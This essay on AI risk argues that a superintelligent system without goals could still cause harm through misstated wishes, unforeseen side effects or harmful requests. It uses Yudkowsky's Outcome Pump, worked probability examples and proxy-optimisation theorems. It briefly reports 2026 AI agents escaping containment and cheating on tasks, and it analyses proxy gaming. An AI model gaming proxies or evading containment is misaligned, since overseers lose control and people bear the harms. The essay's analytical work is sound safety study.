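# Why a superintelligent system that is not an agent could still be dangerous: genies, wishes and intent

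## What it means to be dangerous without being an agent

A superintelligence is a system far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Most arguments that such a system could cause a catastrophe concern agents, which are systems that choose actions for the outcomes they expect. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes in passing that many worries about AI concern agents, "though by no means all". One exception, which is older than modern AI, is the argument that a powerful enough process brings about what somebody specified, and that if the specification leaves out things the person cared about, the result can be disastrous even if the process has no aims of its own. Its proponents usually explain it with stories about genies and wishes.

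The opposing intuition is that a system without goals poses no danger, so building something other than an agent looks like the natural solution. Part of its appeal comes from how the risk is usually argued. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out the standard case in three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, their goals will probably be bad by human lights, and so the future will probably go badly. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) also puts goal-oriented behaviour near the start of its case for expecting human extinction. Without that premise, the later steps have nothing to apply to. News in 2026 reinforced the intuition. In September the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reviewed the year's incidents in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, and the systems that had escaped containment to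 cheat on their tasks were, as the title indicates, agents.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), from LawZero, where Bengio also works, gives the clearest current statement of the intuition. It proposes a predictor with no goals of its own, and argues that a very intelligent system with many actions open to it but no goals "has no reason to use those affordances in any particular direction". That is true, but whoever types the request can supply the direction. The paper compares a thing without preferences to gravity, which pulls an apple down in the same way whoever is asleep under the tree. But something without preferences can still do harm, as gravity does when people walk off cliffs.

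Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that catastrophe requires neither consciousness nor hostility. They also reject the idea that danger simply rises with capability, because so much depends on access, safeguards and the people using the system. A fair version of the claim that a non-agent could be dangerous therefore requires three things: great capability, a wish, and some path from the system's output to the world. It does not apply to intelligence in a sealed box. The wish can be words, code or a score, and the path may just be a person who reads the output and acts on it.

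### Superintelligence and optimisation

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines superintelligence as outperforming large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks, which rules out programs like AlphaGo that excel at one game. As an illustration, the paper describes tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time, though it would still be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful.

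Their informal definition is inspired by a formal measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which defines intelligence as the average performance of an *agent* across all computable tasks. That measure ties capability to agency. The informal definition refers only to performance, so it can also cover systems that are not agents. For example, a system can be superb at predicting the shape of a protein without having any preference about what happens next.

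A capable system does need optimisation, which means selecting, from many possibilities, one that scores very high on some measure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made this point to people who proposed an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. In a reply reprinted in *Superintelligence 15* (a 2014 reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*), he argued that superintelligent answers are extremely rare among a machine's possible outputs, so the machine has to hit a narrow target to produce one. He concluded that the system needs goals in order to decide how to think. His argument shows that good answers take a great deal of selection, but whether that much selection amounts to having a goal is a separate question, and disagreements about oracles are often about that question.

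Selection can do damage whether or not the system counts as an agent. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explained why in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). A system that optimises a function of *n* variables, where the objective depends on only *k* < *n* of them, will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be terrible.

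Suppose a program picks a delivery timetable and scores each candidate only on minutes. The timetable also affects fuel, noise and the drivers' sleep, but these don't count towards the score. Wherever cutting an hour of a driver's sleep saves a minute, the top-scoring timetable cuts it. A search over fifty candidates will probably return a fairly ordinary timetable, with ordinary amounts of sleep, but a search over billions finds the strange one that scores highest. Russell's qualifier "often" is necessary, because a variable that never trades off against the score can stay where it was. The example still shows how added capability can make an unchanged wish more dangerous, even when the program only sorts a list.

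### Three components of agency

Philosophers do not agree on what an agent is. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes the standard view, on which agency requires inner mental states such as beliefs and desires. A rival, functionalist view places agency on a spectrum. Others tie agency to the organisation of living things and conclude that today's language models have none. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines agency by behaviour alone, as continuing to steer towards a target despite obstacles. The same program can pass one test and fail another, so calling a system a "non-agent" is weak support for the claim that it is safe.

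LawZero's account is more useful here because Fornasiere and colleagues break agency into three parts, each a matter of degree. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system, such as displaying a number or running code. *Goal-directedness* is favouring some states of the world over others and behaving accordingly. *Intelligence* is the ability to learn, remember and reason. An entity is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three.

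Goal-directedness is hard to define. In LawZero's usage, a system has a preference when it favors one option over another and the evidence gives it no reason to. LawZero's example is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. A classifier that learns only to fit its observations has no preference among the categories, but giving one category double weight creates a preference.

Grace puts the thermostat at one end of a spectrum. It can only switch the heating on or off and has almost no intelligence, but it is weakly goal-directed because it acts to keep a room at one temperature. Better algorithms and more controls, such as the windows, would eventually turn it into a system that buys research and builds a mining empire to hold one room at 68 degrees. Grace draws the spectrum partly to reassure readers that there may be a wide middle range of machines that reliably push towards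 a result without ever searching for new ways to reach it. Some of those machines could be very useful.

A chess engine is fully goal-directed, since it selects moves in order to win, and it is better at chess than any human. But it can only name a move or, with a robot arm, move a piece, and hardly anyone fears it. Having goals is evidently not enough to make a system dangerous, though it may still be necessary.

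A text predictor, a language model that has learned which words tend to follow which in human writing, is the hardest example to classify. Fornasiere and colleagues count it as not goal-directed relative to the texts it learned from, but add that this can easily change. Further training on instructions or rewards can give it a preference, and so can a harness, the ordinary software that gives a model tools and controls when it runs. Even the raw predictor can behave like an agent when it continues a text, because it reproduces the patterns of the people who wrote such texts, who were agents.

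In these terms, a superintelligent non-agent is at the top of the intelligence scale and near the bottom of the goal-directedness scale, and its affordances could be anything from a printer to a power grid. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and a sceptic about AI risk, attributes nearly all the danger to the affordances. In *The Myth Of AI* (2014) he imagines cheap printable drones that kill people, and argues that it makes no difference whether teenagers, an AI or "an utterly random process" sends them out. In his view, the problem is the actuator, the part that touches the physical world. Lanier means this as a reason to stop talking about AI, but it also implies that harm needs no agent. And the random process is dangerous in his example only because somebody has already designed the drone. A strong search might find a lethal possibility among billions of harmless ones, which chance would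 almost never do.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom's 2014 book divides advanced systems into four "castes", and writers on AI still use the names. An oracle only answers questions; a pocket calculator is already a superhuman oracle for arithmetic. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly in pursuit of very long-term objectives. A tool is not designed to behave in a goal-directed way. It computes and displays options, and people take every action.

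The castes describe how people use a system more than what goes on inside it. Bostrom allows that an oracle could be a mere tool or a full agent whose makers have confined it to answering questions. The difference between a genie and a sovereign is small, since a genie told to "keep the peace" would have no clear point at which it had finished. Each caste can also more or less emulate the others. Someone who asks an oracle for a blueprint and then builds from it gets much of what a genie would have provided. The choice of caste therefore doesn't firmly limit what a system can bring about, and *Superintelligence 15* reports Bostrom's view that the ranking of the castes by safety is less obvious than it looks.

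The guide suggests classifying the same systems both by how goal-directed they are and by how much ongoing control people have over them. Tools are usually low in goal-directedness and under a high degree of human control. But the guide also describes an "autonomous tool", such as a program that reads scientific papers and writes good popular books, unattended, without aiming at any particular effect. Such a system has neither goals nor a supervisor, and much of the reassurance people draw from the word "tool" comes from assuming there is a supervisor.

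### The stories and Wiener's warning

Bostrom's genie belongs to a long tradition of stories about wishes and commands that go wrong. King Midas wishes that everything he touches will turn to gold, and so his bread, wine and daughter do. Tithonus receives immortality without youth and withers forever. In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a lazy boy enchants a broom to fetch water, forgets the words that stop it, and is close to drowning when the magician comes home. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes on a talisman for £200. A man from the factory then tells the parents that machinery has killed their son and that the company, while admitting no liability, offers them £200.

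These wishes go wrong in different ways. Midas's wish covers too much, and Tithonus's lacks a condition. The apprentice gives a good order but doesn't say when to stop. The father asks for a sum of money but doesn't say how it should come. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, the security researchers Raghavan and Schneier (2026) say the stories all feature a creature that grants a wish exactly as worded, to the wisher's regret. They propose a "genie coefficient" to measure how far AI agents drift from what people meant.

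Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, applied the stories of genies and wishes to computers in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He started from programs that had learned to beat their own programmer at checkers, and warned that such machines may work so fast that people understand what they are doing too late for it to matter. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine trained on a war game whose rules for victory differ from what the country wants could win on points at the cost of the nation's survival.

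Wiener concludes from this that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire", a line later writers keep returning to. He limits the warning to machines that people cannot effectively interrupt because the action is too fast or too irrevocable. People word requests badly every day, and they mostly survive by noticing the mistake halfway and correcting course.

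*God and Golem, Inc.*, which Wiener published in 1964, focuses on whether people can check a machine's work before it finishes. We normally get what we want by comparing each intermediate result with what we expected, so the feedback runs through us and we can turn back. If the feedback runs inside a machine that nobody can inspect until the end, the designer has to foresee every step. Failsafe devices help only against dangers that someone has already recognised. Wiener adds that people's lack of power used to protect them from the worst effects of their folly.

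Wiener's examples are mixed evidence for danger without agency. The checkers program and the war machine both favour winning, so they would count as goal-directed under LawZero's definition. The bottle factory and the broom come closer to the case of a dangerous system that is not an agent.

Wiener's 1960 article also includes the *Arabian Nights* story of the fisherman and the jinni among its tales of literal-minded magic, where it does not belong. The fisherman opens a sealed jar and frees a jinni who has sworn to kill whoever releases him. The jinni grants no wish. He is malicious, which requires motives, so he is an agent on almost any definition. If AI systems were like him, the argument would be about hostile agents, and removing their goals would settle it.

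A literal genie bears no malice. It does exactly what the words of a wish describe, and it may have no mind. An indifferent process does not take words as input. It follows a rule or selects among outcomes by a score, like the imaginary wish-granting time machine in Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. An observer who saw only the results might mistake either for the malicious kind, because £200 in exchange for a son looks like spite. Wording the wish more carefully may help with a literal genie, but an indifferent process responds only to its score, so anything the score omits has no influence on the outcome.

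### Three routes to harm

Harm without agency can come about in at least three ways.

Nearly all the folklore is about misstated wishes, where the wisher wants some condition to hold, fails to state it, and gets a result that violates it. Midas would have exempted his daughter if anyone had asked him. Wiener's war game and the delivery timetable are also examples.

Sometimes the wish is sound but *the output has side effects nobody foresaw*. Suppose an oracle supplies a correct formula for a cheap, non-toxic refrigerant, and decades later the gas turns out to be destroying the ozone layer. Human chemists made this mistake with chlorofluorocarbons. Fornasiere and colleagues give a milder example, the influence of recommendation algorithms on public debate. They also take from ecology the lesson that rapid disturbances to a complex system can be catastrophic even when each change looks minor.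 A superintelligence without goals could supply many changes very quickly.

Another danger is *a wish that is itself harmful*, where the system does what the person both said and meant. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents this as one half of a dilemma. An AI that fails to share human goals may seize power, while one that is fully aligned pursues human goals, and plausibly no human can be trusted with so much power. Wiener used the old word "sorcery" for the use of great powers for base purposes. Many people who dismiss the other dangers take this one seriously. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is less concerned about AI wiping out humanity than about some people using it to oppress and kill other people. LawZero accepts that this danger applies to its own design, and expects that access to it will need to be restricted.

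A wrong wish is hard to distinguish from an unforeseen side effect, since anyone can later describe the side effect as a condition missing from the wish. A workable test is whether the wisher already wanted that condition met when making the wish. The parents in Jacobs's story would have said at once that their son must live, whereas nobody in 1930 could have told a chemist to spare the ozone layer. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A system that understands what its user means could repair a badly worded wish. To prevent unforeseen effects, the system would need to know more about the world rather than the user, or people would need to go slowly enough to notice the effects. Understanding the user better doesn't help if the wish itself is harmful, and it may increase the harm.

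## The Outcome Pump: a wish-granting machine with no mind

If a wish can be dangerous in itself, it should still be dangerous when the thing that grants it has no mind. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines such a thing, a time machine he calls an Outcome Pump. The user enters a condition, and sensors check whether it has come about. If it hasn't, the machine resets time and events run again. Someone who connects the pump to a coin, enters "heads" and flips the coin will see heads. Nobody lives through the failed runs, because Yudkowsky stipulates that a future containing a reset is inconsistent and so never happens. The pump can't break the laws of physics, so it can only produce outcomes that might have happened anyway.

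In the story, a fire has trapped the user's elderly mother in a building, and the user, who is in a wheelchair, can't go in after her. The pump can't process English, but it has 3D scanners and pattern-matching software. The user holds up a photograph of the mother's head and shoulders, uses the software to extend the match to the rest of her body, and enters the wish as a distance. The further she is from the centre of the building, the lower the probability of a reset. The user also shouts "Get my mother out of the building!", which has no effect, and presses Enter.

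The user looks around for a fire engine or a strong passer-by. Then the gas main under the building explodes and throws the mother's shattered body high into the air. Her distance from the centre of the building increases quickly, so the outcome scores very well on the measure the user entered.

The pump has an Emergency Regret Button, which is meant to rule out futures that the user regrets. Every wish automatically carries a near-certain reset for any future in which somebody presses the button, so the user never remembers having pressed it. This time the user starts to reach for the button, and a burning beam falls from the sky and kills them. The pump can only register a press, so it doesn't distinguish a user who died horrified before pressing the button from one who was happy with the result. Pressing the button is a proxy for regret, just as distance is a proxy for rescue, and an outcome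 can satisfy both proxies without being what the user wanted.

### Why Yudkowsky left out the mind

The idea came from a science-fiction story that Yudkowsky never finished. *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) describes the story's central device, a physical effect that works backwards through time. If it forces event C to happen, it also forces the earlier event B that leads to C, and the still earlier event A that leads to B. Until then, Yudkowsky had thought of human intelligence and natural selection as opposites, one with foresight and the other blind. The device gave him a third example, which made him look for what all three had in common. He settled on the idea of an optimisation process, which squeezes the future into a narrow region of possibilities.

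Yudkowsky found the Outcome Pump more useful than talk of goals, because people who hear "goal" tend to imagine somebody who wants something. They can then easily imagine an AI that reflects on its goals, or realises that they aren't what its programmers meant to ask for. *My Naturalistic Awakening* points out that these thoughts don't apply to an Outcome Pump, which contains nothing that could realise anything. The example therefore leaves no room to assume that a sufficiently powerful wish-granter would notice when something had gone wrong. Replying to readers years later, under *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky added that an unintelligent mechanism lets him discuss how much a wish has to contain without discussing any particular machine that might carry it out. He also denied that he had meant the essay as a prediction that superintelligent AI would fail to understand people.

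If an agent is something that chooses actions for the outcomes it expects, the pump isn't one, because it has no expectations and selects no actions. It looks more like an agent on a purely behavioural test, because while a wish is in force it steers events towards a target and gets past obstacles. Someone who counts anything that steers events as an agent can say that the story has no bearing on non-agents. But then the advice to "build something that isn't an agent" becomes much harder to follow, because it rules out every device that reliably produces an unlikely result on request.

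An agent with a goal usually has a reason to keep itself running, but the pump does not. A broken pump can't reset anything, so futures in which it breaks are never reset, and the selection favours them. This is why, in Yudkowsky's version, a wish that is too improbable ends in a spontaneous mechanical failure. The mother dies even though nothing in the machine protects it from being switched off.

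Selection, a real process without a mind, has also met a criterion in a way that nobody wanted. Some early biologists, among them Wynne-Edwards, Allee and Brereton, thought that selection in favour of small populations would lead individual animals to hold back from breeding. When experimenters imposed that selection in the laboratory, they got cannibalism, especially of immature females. This makes sense in hindsight, since a cannibal keeps the population small and still has its own offspring. Yudkowsky argues that the biologists saw only the solutions they would have used themselves. The same blind spot makes "get my mother out" sound like a safe request. A human rescuer wouldn't think of blowing up the building, so the person asking doesn't think to forbid it.

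### What the pump does to probabilities

Given a yes-or-no wish, the pump performs a single operation, which statisticians call conditioning. Take every way the next few minutes could go, with the probability each would have had without the pump. Cross out the ones in which the wish fails. Scale up the rest, keeping them in proportion, until they add up to one. If W is the wish coming true and A is one particular way for it to come true, then

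P(A given W) = P(A) / P(W).

Suppose the fire engine is far away, so without the pump the mother has only a 0.0002 chance of an ordinary rescue. She also has a 0.0018 chance of being thrown clear of the building and killed by an explosion. In all other futures she stays inside. When the user enters "out of the building", the two outcomes that meet this condition have a total probability of 0.002, so the pump multiplies the probability of each by 500. The mother now has a 10% chance of being rescued and a 90% chance of being thrown clear and killed.

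A deadly blast was already nine times as likely as a rescue, and the pump does not change that ratio. Nobody would have thought about the ratio before, because both events were so unlikely.

An obvious repair is to add "alive" to the wish. This rules out the deadly blast, but she might still survive the explosion with terrible injuries, an outcome that was previously unlikely enough to ignore. If its probability is 0.0003, the wish "out of the building, alive" gives a 40% chance of rescue (from a probability of 0.0002) and a 60% chance of terrible injury. (Including this outcome from the start would have lowered the first figure for rescue from 10% to about 9%.) The extra word makes a proper rescue four times as likely, but terrible injury is now the most likely result.

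The same arithmetic applies to the regret button. In the first wish, suppose that half of the deadly explosions also kill the nearby user, while in the other half the user survives and presses the button. The pump then discards every blast that the user survives, which leaves a probability of 0.0002 for rescue and 0.0009 for a blast that kills both mother and user. The button therefore raises the chance of rescue from 10% to 18%, and the chance that both die from 45% to 82%. It is of some use on these numbers, and it would do a lot of good if explosions rarely killed bystanders. But it always makes the user's own death more likely, because a dead user can't press it.

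In the story, the wish is a sliding scale rather than a yes-or-no condition, which makes things worse. Yudkowsky lets the user set a different reset probability for each outcome. If heads has a 99% chance of a reset and tails has 1%, a fair coin comes up tails at odds of 99 to 1. To get as much money as possible from a mysterious machine that dispenses cash, the user could set the reset probability at 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100. The $100 outcome is then ten times as likely to avoid a reset, and the user doesn't have to know the largest sum available.

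Suppose a similar scale applies to distance, so that every extra ten metres makes a future ten times as likely to escape a reset. If a rescue leaves the mother 30 metres from the centre and the deadly blast leaves her at 60, this multiplies the blast's odds over the rescue by a thousand, and the rescue's chance falls from 10% to about one in 9,000. A firefighter would stop once she was safely across the road, but on this scale a future is always more likely to escape a reset if she ends up farther away. Yudkowsky observes that a nuclear weapon would satisfy the wish even better, and a more powerful genie could fling her out of the Solar System.

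### The objection that only improbable wishes are dangerous

One commenter on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* argues that its conclusion is wrong because people get out of burning buildings far more often than explosions throw them out. A pump that reruns events until the wish comes true should therefore usually produce a rescue, unless the user wished for something that was already very unlikely.

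The arithmetic confirms this for yes-or-no wishes. If the deadly explosion still has a probability of 0.0018 but firefighters are already on the stairs, making the probability of an ordinary rescue 0.9, the same wish, "out of the building", ends in rescue 99.8% of the time. By the same formula, conditioning can make any disaster at most 1/P(W) times as likely as it was without the pump. That limit was 500 when the wish had a probability of 0.002, and here it is about 1.1.

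The commenter concludes from this that it is better to ask for less. Hardly anything except an explosion could get the mother a hundred metres away within five seconds, but given twenty minutes, firefighters or neighbours could rescue her, or she could walk out herself.

The limit of 1/P(W) applies to yes-or-no wishes, but a wish scored on a steep enough scale can exceed it. With the distance scale described above, even a mother who had a 0.9 chance of rescue is rescued only a third of the time, because the thousandfold bonus for the blast outweighs its rarity. The commenter makes an exception for wishes that strongly favour the explosion, but this exception is large because wishes for as much as possible of something are very common.

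An improbable wish can still be safe if the good ways of fulfilling it are more likely than the bad ones. A winning lottery ticket is extremely unlikely, but the most likely way to get one may well be for the right numbers to come up. If someone wishes for a hundred heads in a row, which has a probability of about one in 10<sup>30</sup>, a sensor fault is vastly more likely than the coins actually landing that way, so the pump delivers a faulty sensor. One commenter suspects that the wish to save the mother might go the same way, with the pump corrupting its own sensors while she stays in the fire.

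With those corrections the objection seems right, and the pump is less dangerous than the story suggests for anyone with ordinary wishes. But such a person has little use for it. The pump multiplies the user's chance of getting the condition they entered by 1/P(W), which is also the most it can multiply the chance of a disaster. That factor is about 1.1 for a wish that would have come true 90% of the time, and 500 for one that would have come true one time in 500. People hope that superintelligence will bring them things like a cure for ageing, which they don't expect to get soon without it. If a superintelligence worked like the pump, the wishes that justified building it would also be the riskiest ones to make.

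This also affects what anyone could learn by testing. Another commenter doubted that such a lethal device would ever reach the public, since manufacturers refine a technology for its users at every stage and no customer would pay for one that destroys the neighbourhood. Yudkowsky replied that a strong enough pump could create stronger pumps, and that methods which worked while the genie was weaker than its user would then stop working. His reply relies on a runaway process that many people doubt, but the arithmetic supports a more modest worry without one. A manufacturer who tested "out of the building" only on fires with firefighters already inside would record two failures in a thousand and could reasonably call the wording safe, yet it would fail nine times in ten for a customer with no firefighters nearby.

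A superintelligence might not work like the pump, which draws its futures from undirected physics, where unlikely things mostly happen by accident. A competent plan can make an otherwise improbable result likely. A bridge has practically no chance of assembling itself across a river, but engineers build bridges all the time through steps that each usually work. A system that picked the best of a thousand plans that human engineers might have drawn up would mostly avoid the exploding gas main, because engineers hardly ever propose such things. One commenter concludes that the trouble in the parable lies less in the wish than in building a machine that samples from such an inhuman distribution. Another replies that physics is itself an inhuman distribution, and expects the constraints on a mature AI to be largely physical too.

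Much of the disagreement about the parable is over whether powerful AI systems search among roughly the plans that people would consider. If they do, the pump exaggerates the danger. This assumption is most plausible for tasks that people already do. It is less plausible for results far beyond anything people have achieved, because there are few human plans to imitate and the system has to find its own.

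### Three kinds of genie

Yudkowsky draws a much stronger conclusion than the arithmetic supports. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* divides genies into those to which a person can safely say "I wish for you to do what I should wish for", those for which no wish is safe, and those that aren't very powerful or intelligent. He puts the pump in the second group.

Yudkowsky tries to repair the wish. Suppose the user forbids any future in which the building's materials end up scattered over a large volume. That rules out the explosion, but the mother could still fall out of a second-storey window and break her neck. The user can forbid that too, but other bad outcomes would remain. Yudkowsky compares this to programming a calculator by entering one sum at a time, with a line for fifteen plus fifteen and another for fifteen plus sixteen. His real-world example is the Open-Source Wish Project, an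 online attempt to write wishes without loopholes. Version 1.1 of its wish for immortality specified how many days of illness a year the wisher would accept. The contributors were guarding against a malicious genie that looks for loopholes. The pump doesn't look for them, but a list of prohibitions would still be incomplete.

On his account, the list never ends because people work out their objections as cases arise rather than storing them as a list. Someone objects to blowing up a burning building with their mother inside because they foresee that she would die and they care whether she lives, not because they already held a belief about that case. Someone who writes prohibitions is trying to record such judgments for every possible course of events, without giving the machine the ability to make them.

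The user cares about much more than her life. A rescue that leaves her badly burned is worse than one that leaves her unhurt, and a rescue by a giant purple monster would leave her alive but traumatised. Most people would reluctantly let the family dog die to save her, but would refuse to trade a stranger's life for hers. Their answer is less clear for a convicted murderer's life, or for every surviving copy of a Bach fugue. The user can't tell beforehand which of these judgements will matter in the future the pump chooses. So Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He grants that this morality is finite, and in the later discussion he guessed that writing it down would take between a hundred and a billion bits. All of that has to get into whatever steers the outcome, and a genie that already had it would hardly need to hear the wish.

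The list of things people care about is convincing, but the step from there to "no wish is safe" is weaker, because a wish only has to exclude enough bad outcomes that the good ones dominate. One commenter argues that each loophole the user closes makes a bad result less likely, even if some always remain. Another suggests stating what the user does want, such as that the mother is alive and well after the fire and within reach of the people who love her, because each positive condition rules out a whole class of disasters.

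If the wish adds "unhurt" to "out of the building, alive", and all the remaining bad possibilities together have an invented probability of 0.000002, the chance of a proper rescue is 99%. Those possibilities might include one commenter's scenario, in which a dam bursts and the water carries her gently out, extinguishes the fire and drowns a town downstream. The wish reaches 99% with three short conditions, none of which mentions Bach.

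How long this lasts again depends on how improbable the good outcome is. If an ordinary rescue had been a hundred times less likely, the same three conditions would give only an even chance, and the user would also have to consider dams. A safe wish therefore needs more conditions as the requested outcome becomes more improbable. Yudkowsky says the problem is worse for wishes that cover a longer time or a wider range than getting one person out of a building.

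Some commenters would have the pump rely on the user's values without writing them down. They would throw away the scanners and have the pump reset time unless the user types in a long password, which the user does only when satisfied with the result. This reverses the default of the regret button, because a dead user can't type the password and so time resets. The wish is short, but it draws on everything the user cares about and can notice. Suppose the chance of a real rescue is 0.0002, and the chance that the password is typed for a bad reason, such as a strange kind of stroke or a gun to the user's head, is 0.00001. The pump then delivers a real rescue about 95% of the time.

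The password doesn't protect against harm that the user doesn't see or that happens after the user has typed it. And if the user asks for something with a one-in-a-billion chance, the strokes and gunmen that could lead to a false password are ten thousand times as likely as the outcome the user wants. One commenter would therefore add a fuse, by letting the pump also stop if some dice come up all sixes. With four dice, this happens once in 1,296 throws, and the chance of rescue drops to about 20% and the chance of a falsely entered password to 1%. The rest of the time the dice come up all sixes and the pump does nothing for the mother, but her chances are still a thousand times better than without the pump.

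A further comment questions whether even the user's complete values would be enough. Taste used to be a fair guide to health, when people could eat only what they found or grew. It became a worse guide once manufacturers could search a much larger range of possible foods for the tastiest. Human judgement in general may likewise be reliable only within the limited range of options people have had to judge so far, and a powerful genie would search far outside that range.

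Another commenter objects to sorting genies into three kinds and prefers a continuum, on which abilities and shared values vary by degree and people accept more risk in exchange for more help. This fits the arithmetic better than "no wish is safe" does. It also fits how people delegate to one another, since a firefighter can carry someone's mother out of a house without sharing that person's views on murderers, chimpanzees or Bach.

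## How much a safe wish has to say: three mathematical models

The probabilities in the story of the burning building were invented, so they can show how a wish might go wrong but not how generally wishes do. Several researchers have tried to prove more broadly that a wish that leaves enough out will end badly once the system carrying it out is powerful enough. In their models, a person values the world in some complicated way but gives the system a simpler measure to optimise. The researchers then derive what happens to the things the person values.

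### When the proxy leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of Russell's remark about omitted variables. In their model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, and people want more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so past some point nobody can increase one without reducing another. A person gives a system a proxy that rises with some attributes and omits the rest. If the system raises the proxy to its maximum and settles there, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value.

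To prove this, suppose that the proxy is at its maximum while one of the omitted attributes is still above its minimum. The system can lower that attribute slightly without lowering the proxy, and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that does count. The proxy then rises, which contradicts the assumption that it was at its maximum, so every omitted attribute must be at its minimum. Russell said that this "often" happens, and in this model it always does because the attributes compete for resources.

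The paper's example is a program that ranks posts for users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four. To represent users' limited attention, the model caps the sum of their squares at 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard.

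Suppose the feed starts with 2 points each for revenue and engagement quality and 6 each for diversity and well-being, for an overall value of 16. Shifting attention towards the measured attributes at first raises overall value, which reaches its maximum of 20 when each attribute has 5 points. The proxy is then 10, but it can still rise to about 14.1 if diversity and well-being fall to zero. Overall value is then also about 14.1, lower than at the start.

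This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once somebody aims at it. Revenue and engagement were a decent guide to the quality of the feed until a program started to maximise them.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), objects that the theorem covers only what he calls subset proxies, which leave out some of the attributes people care about. A proxy could instead include all of those attributes but weight them wrongly, or it could measure something else that usually accompanies what people value. Neth does show that the theorem extends to some proxies of this last kind.

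Neth also criticises a stronger result in the same paper, that enough optimisation makes people worse off without limit. That result requires at least one omitted attribute to be able to fall very far. In the feed example, the lowest possible value is zero. A feed that started with 2 points each for revenue and engagement quality and 4 each for diversity and well-being would total 12, so even the fully optimised version, at 14.1, would be an improvement. The stronger result also rules out any scale of value with a limit on how bad things can get, which seems odd.

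Neth replaces the assumption of unlimited losses with a condition he calls Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every achievable world where it is at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off than they were. This condition is much easier to accept, since most people could name something, such as clean water, that they wouldn't give up completely for any amount of anything else. But it doesn't show how much worse off people would be, or how soon. Neth's results, like the original theorem, describe what happens in the long run.

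### Counting the bits in a safe objective

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to measure how much a safe wish has to contain. They study consequentialist objectives, by which they mean objectives that score outcomes regardless of how they came about. The *true reward* gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1 for how much the designer values it. Nobody can write the true reward down, so the system receives a *proxy reward* instead. The system knows its environment thoroughly and picks the policy, a complete plan of what to do in every situation, with the highest expected proxy reward.

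The paper defines catastrophe by comparing an *uninformed policy* with an *uninformed objective*. An uninformed policy contains no information about the environment or about what the designer wants. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but leaves the world much as it was. An uninformed objective is a random goal that a system pursues with full competence. A superintelligent robot with such a goal would rearrange the world into something nobody asked for, which is likely to be far worse than a robot lying on the floor.

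The upper baseline is the best expected true reward from an uninformed policy, and the lower baseline is the best from an uninformed objective. The *catastrophe threshold* can lie anywhere from just above the lower baseline up to the upper one, and any performance below it counts as catastrophic. "Catastrophic" therefore covers more than extinction. If the threshold is near the top of its range, it includes doing slightly worse than the best uninformed policy.

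The last ingredient is *attainability*, the highest probability with which a fully informed system could bring about one exact outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. Attainability is tiny for most exact outcomes.

Theorem 1 gives the minimum amount of information about the true reward that a proxy must contain for the system's expected performance to reach the threshold:

bits ≥ (1/a) × D(t, b), where D(t, b) = t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b)).

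Here *t* is the threshold and *a* is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. The baseline term *b* is the lower baseline plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that the best uninformed objective produces. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probabilities differ. If the designer conveys the proxy in a fixed-length message, the message must contain at least this many bits.

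With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline term of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, D is about 2.33 bits, and dividing it by the attainability gives about 2.3 million bits.

A simplified version of the model in the same paper explains both factors. Suppose every outcome is either safe or unsafe, only one in a hundred is safe, and each is randomly assigned one of a million labels. One label is then drawn. Only outcomes with that label are attainable, and the system picks the one with the highest proxy reward. The designer doesn't know which label will be drawn, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome highest under each one. A proxy with no information about the true reward does this 1% of the time. Raising this to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits per label, or 2.33 million bits in total. So D is the minimum number of bits needed to make the choice under one label sufficiently reliable,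 and 1/*a* is roughly the number of labels the designer has to cover without knowing which will be drawn.

The minimum number of bits depends far more on attainability than on the baseline. Making attainability a hundred times smaller raises the minimum from 2.3 million bits to 233 million. Making the baseline term a hundred times smaller raises it only to 5.6 million, because that term enters through a logarithm. Lowering the threshold also greatly reduces the minimum. A designer who would settle for 0.02, barely above the baseline term, needs only about 5,600 bits.

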